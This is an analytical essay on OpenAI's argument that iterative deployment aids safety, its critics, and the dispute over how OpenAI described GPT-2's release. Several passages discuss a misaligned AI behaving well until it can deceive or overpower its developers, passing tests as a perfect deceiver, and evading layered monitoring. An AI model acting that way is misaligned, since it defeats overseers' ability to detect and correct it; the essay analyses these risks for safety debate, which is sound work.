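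His reply also depends on the world having enough time to react to the slightly worse versions. Tom Davidson treated this as the more important issue in his report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy. He was less concerned with the step from human-level AI to superintelligence than with how long the world would spend with AI that fell short of human ability but already had huge effects. If that period lasts only a few months, the absence of a sudden jump may make little practical difference.

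### Objection 2: safety lessons may not carry over, and the first failure may be irreversible

The second objection holds even if Christiano is right about capabilities. Developers can fix misbehaviour by trial and error if they can see it. But if a system has a goal they did not intend, and understands that they would retrain it if they found out, it has a reason to behave well until it can deceive or overpower them. Its good behaviour would then no longer be evidence that it is safe, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

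In 2022, Soares described a related problem he called the "sharp left turn". He argued that as an AI becomes more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than the good behaviour its developers trained into it. He expected this to happen abruptly, though the objection doesn't require that. Yudkowsky stressed that engineers normally get safety right by failing and trying again, but if the system that fails can overpower humanity, nobody will be left to try again.

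Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests on a system and sees no deception. A perfect deceiver would pass them all, just as a trustworthy system would, so the clean record doesn't help tell them apart. But if a deceiver slips up in 1% of tests, its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the clean record is fairly strong evidence of honesty.

The strongest reply to the objection is that if capabilities grow gradually, careless deceivers should appear before perfect ones. Developers would catch a system clumsily trying to mislead them while it was too weak to do much damage, and could study how the problem arose. If capabilities jumped, systems might skip the clumsy stage.

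OpenAI added to this reply in its 2022 alignment plan. It wanted to build AI systems that were better than people at alignment research, then use them to help align their successors. OpenAI hoped these systems would be easier to align than an AGI because they could be narrower. People would still have to judge the systems' proposals, but checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. If progress is gradual, each system only has to help align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

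Critics doubted both parts. A developer that catches a clumsy deceiver and trains the behaviour away may get an honest system or a more skilful deceiver, and the same tests cannot distinguish the two. As for the assistants, OpenAI admitted in its plan that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In a post written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing a plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. But they rejected the plan itself, which they saw as a way to "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

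The second objection is very hard to test. Its supporters expect a dangerous system and a safe one to look alike until it is too late, so they can explain away any amount of good behaviour. In his comments to Altman, Soares pointed out that developers can also learn from existing systems by working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A reliable method of this kind would not depend on the model's outward behaviour. Soares thought there were years of such work to do on existing models, and he wanted developers to do it before they built stronger ones.

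OpenAI learned about spam, racist role-play and limits on text length from its 2020 to 2022 deployments, but we can infer little from this about a model that conceals its aims. The critics' objection could be wrong, but OpenAI's record with GPT-3 was not evidence against it.

### Objection 3: fast releases leave no time to adapt and speed up competitors

In the third objection, critics took OpenAI's argument at face value and asked why the company was moving so quickly. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared Altman's post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise would be welcome, but ExxonMobil would still be pumping oil in the meantime.

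Alexander argued that a developer that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one AI system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander said that nobody thought society had adapted to any of them, and that OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do years of research in secret and then release everything at once.

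Alexander also worried that even a harmless chatbot could attract money and rivals to the field, and so bring dangerous AI closer. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. If both forecasts had been right, the time alignment researchers had to prepare would have fallen from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted, but his argument requires only some acceleration.

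He tried to work out what OpenAI might say in its defence, and suggested three arguments:

- A responsible developer with a two-year lead should keep it until dangerous systems are near, when two extra years of safety research would be worth more. If it slows down now, less careful rivals will catch up and the lead will be gone.
- Developers should find the easy algorithmic improvements early. Further progress would then depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
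- A frightening but limited accident could persuade governments to act. It would be better for this to happen five years before the truly dangerous systems than five months before.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, gives the most careful version of the reply. Altman had written that many people at OpenAI considered this combination the safest. Hadshar and Lintz set out to make the best case for it and found the case stronger than they had expected. They argued that a slow takeoff is safer, and that it is more likely if AGI arrives soon because the world may now have less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use to train more capable AI.

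Suppose the computing power available to a large developer doubles every year, and a moratorium stops all training for six years. When the moratorium ends, the developer can immediately train a model with 64 times as much computation as its last one. Without the moratorium, it would have trained models of several sizes in between and could have examined each. A pause could therefore create an overhang that leads to the kind of sudden change its supporters fear.

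Hadshar and Lintz also argued that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, since researchers would by then have powerful systems to study. But they recognised that even if a slow takeoff is safer and reaching AGI soon makes one more likely, the extra years of preparation before a later AGI could still be worth more.

Alexander had doubts about how this would work in practice. DeepMind had once thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Then Google, Facebook and Anthropic produced language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small companies did the same with image generators. A company can't save a lead for later if its competitors catch up that quickly. The alignment researchers he spoke to said they already had more than enough to study in existing models. The strategy would also work only if the companies that were racing became careful later,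 just when their products were most valuable.

OpenAI took the effect on competitors seriously enough to ask expert forecasters, before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, how the launch might accelerate the field. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. The overhang argument also fits poorly with Altman's efforts, by early 2024, to raise money to expand the manufacture of AI chips. More chips would make more computing power available for the next breakthrough, so a developer that wanted to keep the overhang small would have had reason not to increase the supply.

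Alexander still thought Altman's post was good news and hoped people would hold OpenAI to it, but he wanted firmer conditions for when OpenAI would act. OpenAI's Charter promised to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival, typically once that rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Alexander asked who would estimate that chance, and who would decide what counted as AGI or as safety-conscious. The promise to rethink continuous deployment was even less specific, so OpenAI could keep releasing models as long as it judged that the benefits outweighed the downsides.

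## OpenAI's March 2025 statement and its argument for deployment

In 2023, OpenAI mostly said that it would prefer AGI to arrive gradually. In March 2025, it wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now expected AGI to arrive this way, and it used this to argue that releasing AI systems helps make them safe. The argument takes up a few paragraphs near the top of a long web page that mostly describes OpenAI's safety methods. OpenAI called the page a snapshot of its current thinking and invited people who disagreed to respond.

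### The argument in steps

OpenAI contrasts two worlds. In a discontinuous world, AI goes at a single moment from solving toy problems to changing the world. Today's systems reveal little about that moment, so a developer can only practise for it by treating them more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now believes that progress is continuous, and it reasons from there roughly as follows:

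1. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. The way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one.
3. Developers can't learn enough in the laboratory, so they have to test systems in the real world.
4. Deployment therefore "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's argument for deployment depends on its point about real-world testing, which appears only later on the page. Without that point, the argument would show only that developers should study their systems, which they can do without releasing them.

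OpenAI adds that iterative deployment gives society time to adapt and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. Getting the benefits sooner is a reason to release a model, but it doesn't show that the release is safe. The Decoder said that learning from deployment also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. At the time, the company was releasing reasoning models, which it called a new paradigm, and wanted to learn from how people used them.

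OpenAI's contrast between two worlds leaves out threshold effects. Because of these effects, a developer may have to combine two approaches that OpenAI presents as alternatives, learning from its current systems and treating some of them with more caution than they seem to need.

### What OpenAI takes for granted

Gradual progress alone doesn't get OpenAI to its conclusion. The company also needs four things to be true, and it doesn't argue for any of them at length:

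- What a developer learns from one system still holds for the next.
- A developer can undo its mistakes before the harm becomes permanent.
- There is enough time between releases to find problems, understand them and fix them.
- Public release teaches a developer more than restricted testing does, and enough more to justify the extra risk.

Releasing models in small steps doesn't guarantee enough time to fix problems. Suppose capability grows by one point a month, and a developer needs six months to get from the first sign of a problem to a working fix. By then its best model will have gained six points, whether the developer released one new model or six. If AI speeds up research so that capability grows by three points a month, the gap becomes 18 points, and the fix has to work on a much stronger system than the one in which the problem first appeared.

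OpenAI has better grounds for thinking that it learns more from public release than from restricted testing. Some failures are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every million, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while 100 million conversations with the public would produce about 100 cases. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this, since customers misused it in ways the company had not expected. But discovering a flaw this way means that the model does something dangerous about 100 times. That may be acceptable if it gives offensive answers, but not if it gives working instructions for a biological weapon.

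### How far the hedges go

OpenAI qualifies its argument in several places, most candidly on whether lessons from one model transfer to the next. It warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. It also regards insights from earlier models and other training methods as "not definitive", so studying the current system provides useful evidence about the next one but isn't enough by itself. The warning also applied to the reasoning models OpenAI was then releasing, because a new paradigm might make older lessons unreliable.

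OpenAI argues for transfer on the grounds that some safety methods should improve as models become more capable. It had found that AI-written criticisms helped people notice flaws, and that o1, its first reasoning model, could use its reasoning to improve its own alignment. The company believed that more intelligent AI could help align superintelligence, but conceded that this was "not yet proven".

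Critics questioned both examples. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), published in a MIRI series whose writers speak only for themselves, pointed out that the research on AI-written criticisms dated from June 2022, a year before OpenAI itself announced that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. This objection doesn't apply to the o1 result, which came later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, addressed the kind of method behind that result in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thought that having a model reason about its rules worked very well for everyday safety and would get better in the short term. But he predicted disaster if a far more capable system applied any fixed set of rules to situations unlike those in its training, and experience with current models can't settle whether he is right.

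OpenAI acknowledges that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. To make an irreversible mistake less likely, it might then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs, such as a drug design. These precautions limit the argument for deployment. If OpenAI would study its most dangerous models without releasing them publicly, then public deployment aids safety only below some level of risk, which the statement doesn't specify. The statement also doesn't restrict these measures to misuse. As worded, they would let OpenAI keep using a model it suspected of deceiving its operators, provided it did so in a constrained environment.

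OpenAI also relies on layers of protection, so that every layer would have to fail before an incident occurred. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expects something close to the second case from a highly capable model whose safety training has failed, because the skills that help it pass tests would also help it evade monitoring and investigation. He would count four additional layers as perhaps one. He thinks layers work better against misuse and against strange but non-malicious failures, which are the problems OpenAI had the most experience with.

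OpenAI's statement gives the least support for its assumption that there will be enough time to learn. It notes that models have grown steadily more useful, but it also expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. MIRI's response called this incoherent and added that being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it any safer. The response was wrong to read OpenAI as predicting centuries of change within a few years, since the company gave a date only for the start of the transformation. Still, OpenAI gave no estimate of the pace, so it had no basis for assuming that it would have time to learn.

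OpenAI could answer that it wants to develop safeguards for dangers that are not yet causing harm, partly by testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities. A developer that starts early needs less time after the first warning, but it has to guess correctly what to prepare for. Yet OpenAI's main reason for learning from deployment is that it doubts anyone can predict all the problems in advance.

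OpenAI ends the statement by saying it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. This offers limited protection, because the clearest evidence of a sudden jump in capabilities would be the jump itself. A developer that took this possibility seriously would keep some precautions that make sense only if the next system might be very different. OpenAI's plans to contain autonomous systems and ensure that people can switch off their capabilities could be such precautions. However, the MIRI author recalls that in 2015 Sam Altman was not very optimistic that measures such as isolated computers would work against anything except accidental errors.

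Given its hedges, OpenAI's argument supports only the claim that deployment helps with safety when people can see a model's failures and recover from them, which is narrower than the conclusion OpenAI draws.

### Phase changes and when to stop

Mowshowitz thought most of the statement was very good, and he agreed that, for now, releasing models with proper precautions does more good than harm. He also agreed that AI would not go instantly from nearly useless to improving itself. But he thought OpenAI was far too confident that there would be no abrupt "phase changes", by which he meant points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, as plausible past cases of discontinuous progress.

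This evidence is thin, because Mowshowitz wrote that these releases felt discontinuous but gave no measurements and no example of a safeguard that one of them had defeated. OpenAI could reply that models grew steadily more useful across all five releases and that it learned from the use of each. But OpenAI's continuous series and Mowshowitz's phase changes could both be real, because steady improvement can have abrupt effects when it crosses a threshold.

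He gave one example of how this might happen in the future. Having to check an AI's work limits how useful the AI can be. Suppose an AI does an hour's work in one minute, but a person needs ten minutes to check it. The work then takes 11 minutes, a little over five times as fast as a person working alone. If the AI becomes reliable enough for people to skip the check, the work goes 60 times as fast. A small gain in reliability could be enough for people to stop checking, which would also remove the person most likely to notice a problem.

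OpenAI makes human control one of its five core principles and says people must be able to intervene when AI systems act autonomously. Mowshowitz approves of that aim, but he doesn't see how OpenAI could hold to it when others would gain by giving their AI systems more authority. He expects competition to push companies to remove people from the process as soon as those people stop contributing to it.

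He therefore accepted iterative deployment only if developers also used it to work out when to stop. In his view, a developer that waits for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will inevitably respond too late. He also thought a company could responsibly move much faster with models on its own servers than with models it had published, because it would have better options if something went wrong.

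OpenAI accepts that the risks of deployment could come to outweigh the benefits. In 2023 it promised to revise its plans for continuous deployment if that happened, and in 2025 it was more specific about what it might do instead. The 2025 commitment is weaker in another respect. OpenAI said it would work hard to reduce such risks so that people could still have the model's benefits, but it didn't mention halting development or name a finding that would make it stop. It did refer readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy on severe risks, for what it called clear deployment criteria.

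When to stop is especially important for OpenAI's hope of using AI to align superintelligence. In 2022 the company conceded that even the least capable models that could help with this might be too dangerous. The MIRI author points out that nobody knows at what level of capability models become useful for alignment or become dangerous, how far apart those levels are, or whether they meaningfully differ. If progress is continuous and models become useful first, a developer could in principle stop before they become dangerous, but it would have to recognise the dangerous level before reaching it. OpenAI says it will gather evidence as it builds more capable models and may change its approach.

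The MIRI author, like Miles Brundage, thought this reversed the burden of proof. On this view, a company building something that it can't yet control and thinks could cause human extinction has to show that it won't. The author compared OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that cast doubt on the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer. The comparison is harsh, because the tobacco companies were playing down a danger that others had documented, while OpenAI acknowledged a risk of "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But acknowledging the risk is hardly a reason to proceed, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement why learning by building is better than waiting.

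### Objections to learning in public

The Fortune article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported further criticism from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He noted that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from those it had deployed before, and he wasn't convinced that the impact would change little from one system to the next.

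OpenAI has a record of releasing incrementally better models to the public, and it says it tests them before and after release, but it does not promise to keep each improvement small. Frequent small releases would make it easier to trace a new problem to a particular change, but they would not give the company more time to fix it.

Trager also found it strange that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from theory when it could use every available tool. But OpenAI says that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. It also hopes that future AI will make formal verification (using mathematical proof to check how a system behaves) practical on a large scale.

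Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities and behaviours before developers have fully mitigated them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI answers that it measures risks before release, has outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and sets criteria that a model has to meet.

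Chaudhry's standard is also very demanding, because no developer can fully mitigate a harm it hasn't yet discovered, and OpenAI argues that some harms come to light only in use. He does identify a problem of consent, since the company decides how much risk is acceptable for the sake of learning and other people bear much of it. OpenAI says societies will have to decide democratically about the trade-offs AI brings, but it doesn't propose giving anyone outside the company a say over a particular release.

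Chaudhry saw the statement as part of a wider effort by OpenAI to minimise government oversight. In it, OpenAI supports government expertise on AI safety and "common sense rules of the road", and presents its voluntary commitments as something to follow until laws are in place. The statement doesn't show what the company was asking of governments elsewhere.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the page felt like "marketing". He called it a way to hype AGI and an excuse to release products without testing them properly in isolation. OpenAI does describe testing in isolation, mostly for risks it can't yet observe in the real world. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but doesn't make them false.

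Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was mainly a business decision, for OpenAI as for its competitors. He considered it "essentially a coincidence" that the safety case also supported it for the time being. If he is right, OpenAI will not face a real test of its principles until a release would be profitable but unsafe.

Nolan also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned releasing models in stages to larger and larger groups of users. It did say it might limit models to trusted users in the future if the risks became unacceptable. To Trager, the company seemed to be preparing justifications for departing from its earlier safety standards without having made the case that the new ones were better.

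### ChatGPT as a "Rorschach test"

OpenAI compares its 2022 release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist interprets what people see in inkblots. It says that people in the field who expected discontinuous progress saw the release as bad for AGI safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn. OpenAI doesn't name anyone on either side or give other evidence for this claim.

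Mowshowitz replied that the main effects of ChatGPT had little to do with continuity. It set off a huge increase in AI use, interest and spending, brought money and attention to OpenAI, and helped turn it into a product company. People can disagree about whether these effects were good on balance, whatever they think about jumps in capability. He added that releasing a model can help competitors copy it, and that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready also affects other developers' decisions.

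A debate from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, provides a small check on OpenAI's claim. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making change faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He also expected researchers to do most of the effective safety work on systems much closer to posing a risk. Both are gradualist arguments against holding back, so they fit OpenAI's account.

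But in the comments on the RLHF post, Christiano said it was reasonable to consider the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision". He was replying to Oliver Habryka, who guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought the estimate was far too high, because ChatGPT made such an impact only by showing people how good language models already were, and they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

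Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside large technology companies, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Both men acknowledged that these were guesses.

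They were arguing about money, competition and how soon someone else would have had the same effect. Neither based his estimate on whether capabilities would jump. One exchange isn't enough to establish how the whole field divided, but Scott Alexander's complaint about the pace of OpenAI's releases didn't depend on expecting a jump either.

The statement leaves out an argument OpenAI could have made, that continuity makes a race less dangerous because no competitor could win with a single leap and governments would see the danger growing. In 2023 OpenAI had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, but its 2025 list of possible failures doesn't mention a race between AI companies. That list covers misuse, misaligned AI and disruption to society, and it mentions authoritarian regimes pulling ahead of democratic ones.

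Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had an early version of its model Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei was speaking more than three years later, and his account reflects well on his company. Even a developer who expected entirely smooth progress could have feared an arms race.

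## The dispute over how OpenAI described GPT-2

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old view that AGI would arrive in a single moment. On that view, OpenAI wrote, developers learn about safety by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company said it took this approach with GPT-2, when it "initially didn't release the model due to concerns about malicious applications".

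Miles Brundage objected on X on Wednesday 5 March 2025, a few days at most after the statement appeared. He had joined OpenAI in 2018 and led its policy research for several years. According to Nolan, he praised the "bulk" of the statement but said it rewrote the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". He made four claims, and some are better supported than others:

- OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally, which was consistent with its present policy.
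- The decision did not rest on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.
- The caution was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2019.
- The statement sets up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify caution.

Brundage co-wrote the February 2019 announcement with six others, so he knew the decision first-hand and also had a reason to defend it. OpenAI's representatives did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, so the company's side of the argument has to come from the statement and older documents.

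### How the wording changed

OpenAI edited the passage after publishing it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version that differs from the current page in at least four places.

| Passage | Mowshowitz's quotation | OpenAI's present page |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in a discontinuous world | practising for AGI "leads to" treating systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "safety lessons come from" treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
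| GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |
| Harm to society | "social tensions, disparities and inequality" | "increasing social tensions and inequality" |
| Fifth core principle | "Shared Responsibility" | "Community effort" |

Mowshowitz's version is almost certainly the earlier one. Brundage put the word "disproportionate" in quotation marks in his posts, while Nolan's article of Friday 7 March already quotes "outsized caution". If Brundage was quoting the page, OpenAI changed that sentence between Wednesday and Friday. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* quotes OpenAI with "outsized" and Brundage with "disproportionate", without noting the mismatch. It also attributes the phrases "continuous path" and "iteratively deploying and learning" to the statement. Neither phrase is on the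 current page, so OpenAI may have changed more than the table shows.

The word "initially" is harder to date. Nolan wrote that OpenAI said it "didn't release" GPT-2, which could reflect the old text or just be her summary.

OpenAI's page has no note about any of these edits. Their timing is consistent with the company responding to Brundage, but it doesn't show that he caused them. Two of the four edits are unrelated to GPT-2 and look like ordinary copy-editing.

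Adding "initially" corrected a factual error, since OpenAI published the full model within nine months, but the sentence still leaves out the small version that OpenAI released on the first day. In a subtler edit, the GPT-2 passage went from saying only that expecting a sudden AGI leads to too much caution to saying that developers at least learn something from the caution. Both versions say OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, which is the claim Brundage disputed.

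Nolan read the statement as a concession. She wrote that OpenAI had "essentially argued" that some of its former critics were right and that its fears of misuse had proved overblown. In her account, OpenAI attributed some of the excess to safety and policy staff who assumed AGI would emerge suddenly. But OpenAI mentioned neither the critics nor any group of staff in the statement, and it didn't say whether the feared misuse occurred. The word "outsized" does suggest that OpenAI thinks it was more careful than GPT-2's visible abilities required, but by the statement's reasoning, a developer should be that careful if AGI will come suddenly. Read strictly, OpenAI was saying that it had been wrong to prepare for AGI to arrive that way.

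### A release in steps

Brundage wrote that OpenAI released GPT-2 "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step". The record supports him, since his 2019 report with Solaiman and colleagues describes staged release as a way to leave time for analysing risks and benefits as the models got larger. Press coverage in 2025 obscured this. TechCrunch described a demonstration for selected news outlets and then a "partial version" six months later, but left out the releases in February and May.

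Brundage went too far in calling the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. His other word, "foreshadowed", is more accurate. OpenAI adopted staged release as a policy only in May 2019, and what it learned affected when it published finished models, not how it built the next one.

Mowshowitz also defended the release because iterative deployment lets a developer test whether a model is harmful "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", and he thought OpenAI had done exactly that. But once OpenAI had published the files for a version of GPT-2, it couldn't turn that version off and could only hold back the next one.

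This makes GPT-2 a poor example for OpenAI's argument. In the statement, OpenAI contrasts its caution in 2019 with a policy that it mostly applies to models on its own servers, where it can withdraw access. The fairer comparison is with its 2025 advice on publishing model files, which says a developer should consider how a malicious party could modify the model, including by training it further. OpenAI had looked into this in 2019. It noted in its original announcement that further training on Amazon reviews let GPT-2 produce new reviews with a chosen star rating and product category, and it later listed this demonstration among the factors it weighed in deciding what to release. OpenAI therefore still recommends some of the caution that it now calls outsized.

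### Whether OpenAI expected a sudden leap

In a post that Nolan quotes, Brundage asked which part of the GPT-2 decision had depended on a belief in sudden AGI, and answered "None of it." The best evidence for his views is an interview he gave on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* (2019). He said that people exaggerated the divide between short-term and long-term concerns about AI, partly because they were too confident that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously. He saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". Brundage, one of the people behind the GPT-2 decision, therefore already held in 2019 the view that OpenAI presented as new in 2025.

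In the same interview, Brundage said that OpenAI had based the decision explicitly on the potential for misuse, and had announced it openly to encourage debate and establish a norm for other laboratories. He was impressed that GPT-2 could write coherent text much faster than people, and in much larger quantities. He also pointed out that a trained model is easy to copy, which affects how a developer should release it.

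Jack Clark, who gave the interview with him, compared the announcement to a manufacturer telling the press that its lawnmower sometimes leaks a little oil. Clark wanted to see whether journalists would discuss AI's risks better if a developer raised them first. Neither man's reasons depend on a leap to AGI.

But Brundage and Clark worked on policy, and other people at OpenAI may have thought differently. The most useful evidence for the company's account is an email exchange from January 2016, weeks after its founding. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public by OpenAI and through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder, had received an email warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make things more dangerous. The compilation conceals the sender's name, but a copy published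 by Internal Tech Emails is signed "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The email linked to a Slate Star Codex blog essay called "Should AI Be Open?", and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a very fast leap to powerful AI. If one occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He added that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

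OpenAI (2024) quoted the part about openness in a post responding to Musk's lawsuit, to show that Musk had understood that the company's mission did not require it to publish AGI. The technology news site VentureBeat took the emails to mean that Sutskever was worried about a hard takeoff. Sutskever probably took the possibility seriously, because his advice about openness follows from it. But he was summarising someone else's essay, wrote "if a hard takeoff occurs", and didn't say how likely he thought it was.

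The fear of a sudden leap expressed in this email could plausibly have helped make OpenAI willing to withhold research, and GPT-2 was the first major case. Sutskever co-wrote the 2019 announcement, which justified withholding the model by quoting the Charter's prediction that OpenAI would publish less in future.

In other emails, OpenAI's founders gave reasons to withhold research that don't depend on a leap in AI capabilities. In November 2015, before OpenAI's public launch, Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the company released any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a draft reply to a Wired fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He also argued that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep a bad actor in check, which is more plausible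 if no single system leaps far ahead.

Views at OpenAI also changed between 2016 and 2019. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI couldn't yet build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large computing clusters mattered less. By early 2017, according to the company's 2024 post, its leaders had concluded that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power. An email from early 2016 is therefore weak evidence of what they believed when they withheld GPT-2 three years later, although their 2017 conclusion doesn't rule out a sudden leap.

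OpenAI was using GPT-2 to practise for more powerful models. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner it co-hosted with the Partnership on AI in March 2019, at which the guests acted as an imaginary technology company's review panel and decided whether to publish some research. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it hoped the staged release would be a useful "test case" for developers of future powerful models. The 2025 statement associates this kind of practice with a discontinuous world, but such practice is just as useful when progress is gradual.

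Some of OpenAI's leaders may have expected a sudden AGI, and this may have made them more willing to withhold research in general. But the documented reason for withholding GPT-2 is concern about misuse. OpenAI's own sentence gives the same reason, which is a problem for its account. If the company withheld GPT-2 because it thought people could use the model to do harm, it was responding to the power GPT-2 appeared to have, and its caution was not outsized relative to that power. Brundage's "none of it" is well supported as a description of the stated reasons and of his own thinking, but he can't rule out that a colleague had another motive.

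### Judging the caution by what OpenAI knew

Brundage accepted that, in hindsight, releasing GPT-2 immediately would probably have been fine. But he asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate "ex ante", meaning on the information available beforehand. A precaution can be reasonable on that information even if it later proves unnecessary.

Suppose delaying a model forgoes 9 units of benefit, and the delay would prevent a 5% chance that immediate release causes 400 units of harm. The expected harm is 5% of 400, or 20 units, which is more than twice the lost benefit, so the delay is worthwhile. Yet in 95 cases out of 100, the release would have caused no harm and the delay will look needless. Over 100 such decisions, a developer that always waits loses 900 units of benefit and prevents an average of 2,000 units of harm. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance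 of harm is above 2.25% (9 divided by 400).

Nobody has the real figures for GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI knew that on familiar subjects the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time, but it didn't know how readers would respond. The Cornell results on credibility, which VentureBeat reported that August, came too late to justify the original decision, but they suggest the worry was not absurd.

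The example also assumes that the delay prevents all of the harm. If other groups can build and publish the same model, it prevents only part. At 25%, the delay saves 5 units and loses 9, so it is a mistake even though the danger is real. It has to prevent at least 45% of the harm to make up for the loss. Some of the best objections in 2019 were about how much of the harm a delay could prevent. Howard pointed out that a foreign government could easily pay for its own disinformation campaign. This implies that withholding GPT-2 would do little to stop the most capable attackers, but not that the model was harmless.

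Brundage's claim is therefore convincing for the first few months and more doubtful for the last few. A short pause gave people time to prepare while few groups had a comparable model. By late August, when anyone could use the Brown students' copy, holding back the full version prevented much less. Brundage said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, but he named none of them, and many AI researchers thought the company was exaggerating the threat.

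OpenAI offers no evidence that its caution over GPT-2 was excessive, and it seems not to have thought so at the time. In its next major decision, in 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers, partly so that it could respond to misuse. OpenAI also wanted revenue, however, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it thought about the earlier caution.

Mowshowitz thought the concerns about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight. He worried that if people concluded that OpenAI had looked foolish, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, they would be badly prepared for a model that really was dangerous.

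### The burden of proof

Finally, Brundage told his followers that the GPT-2 passage "feels as if" it sets up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist" and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Without that evidence, a company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

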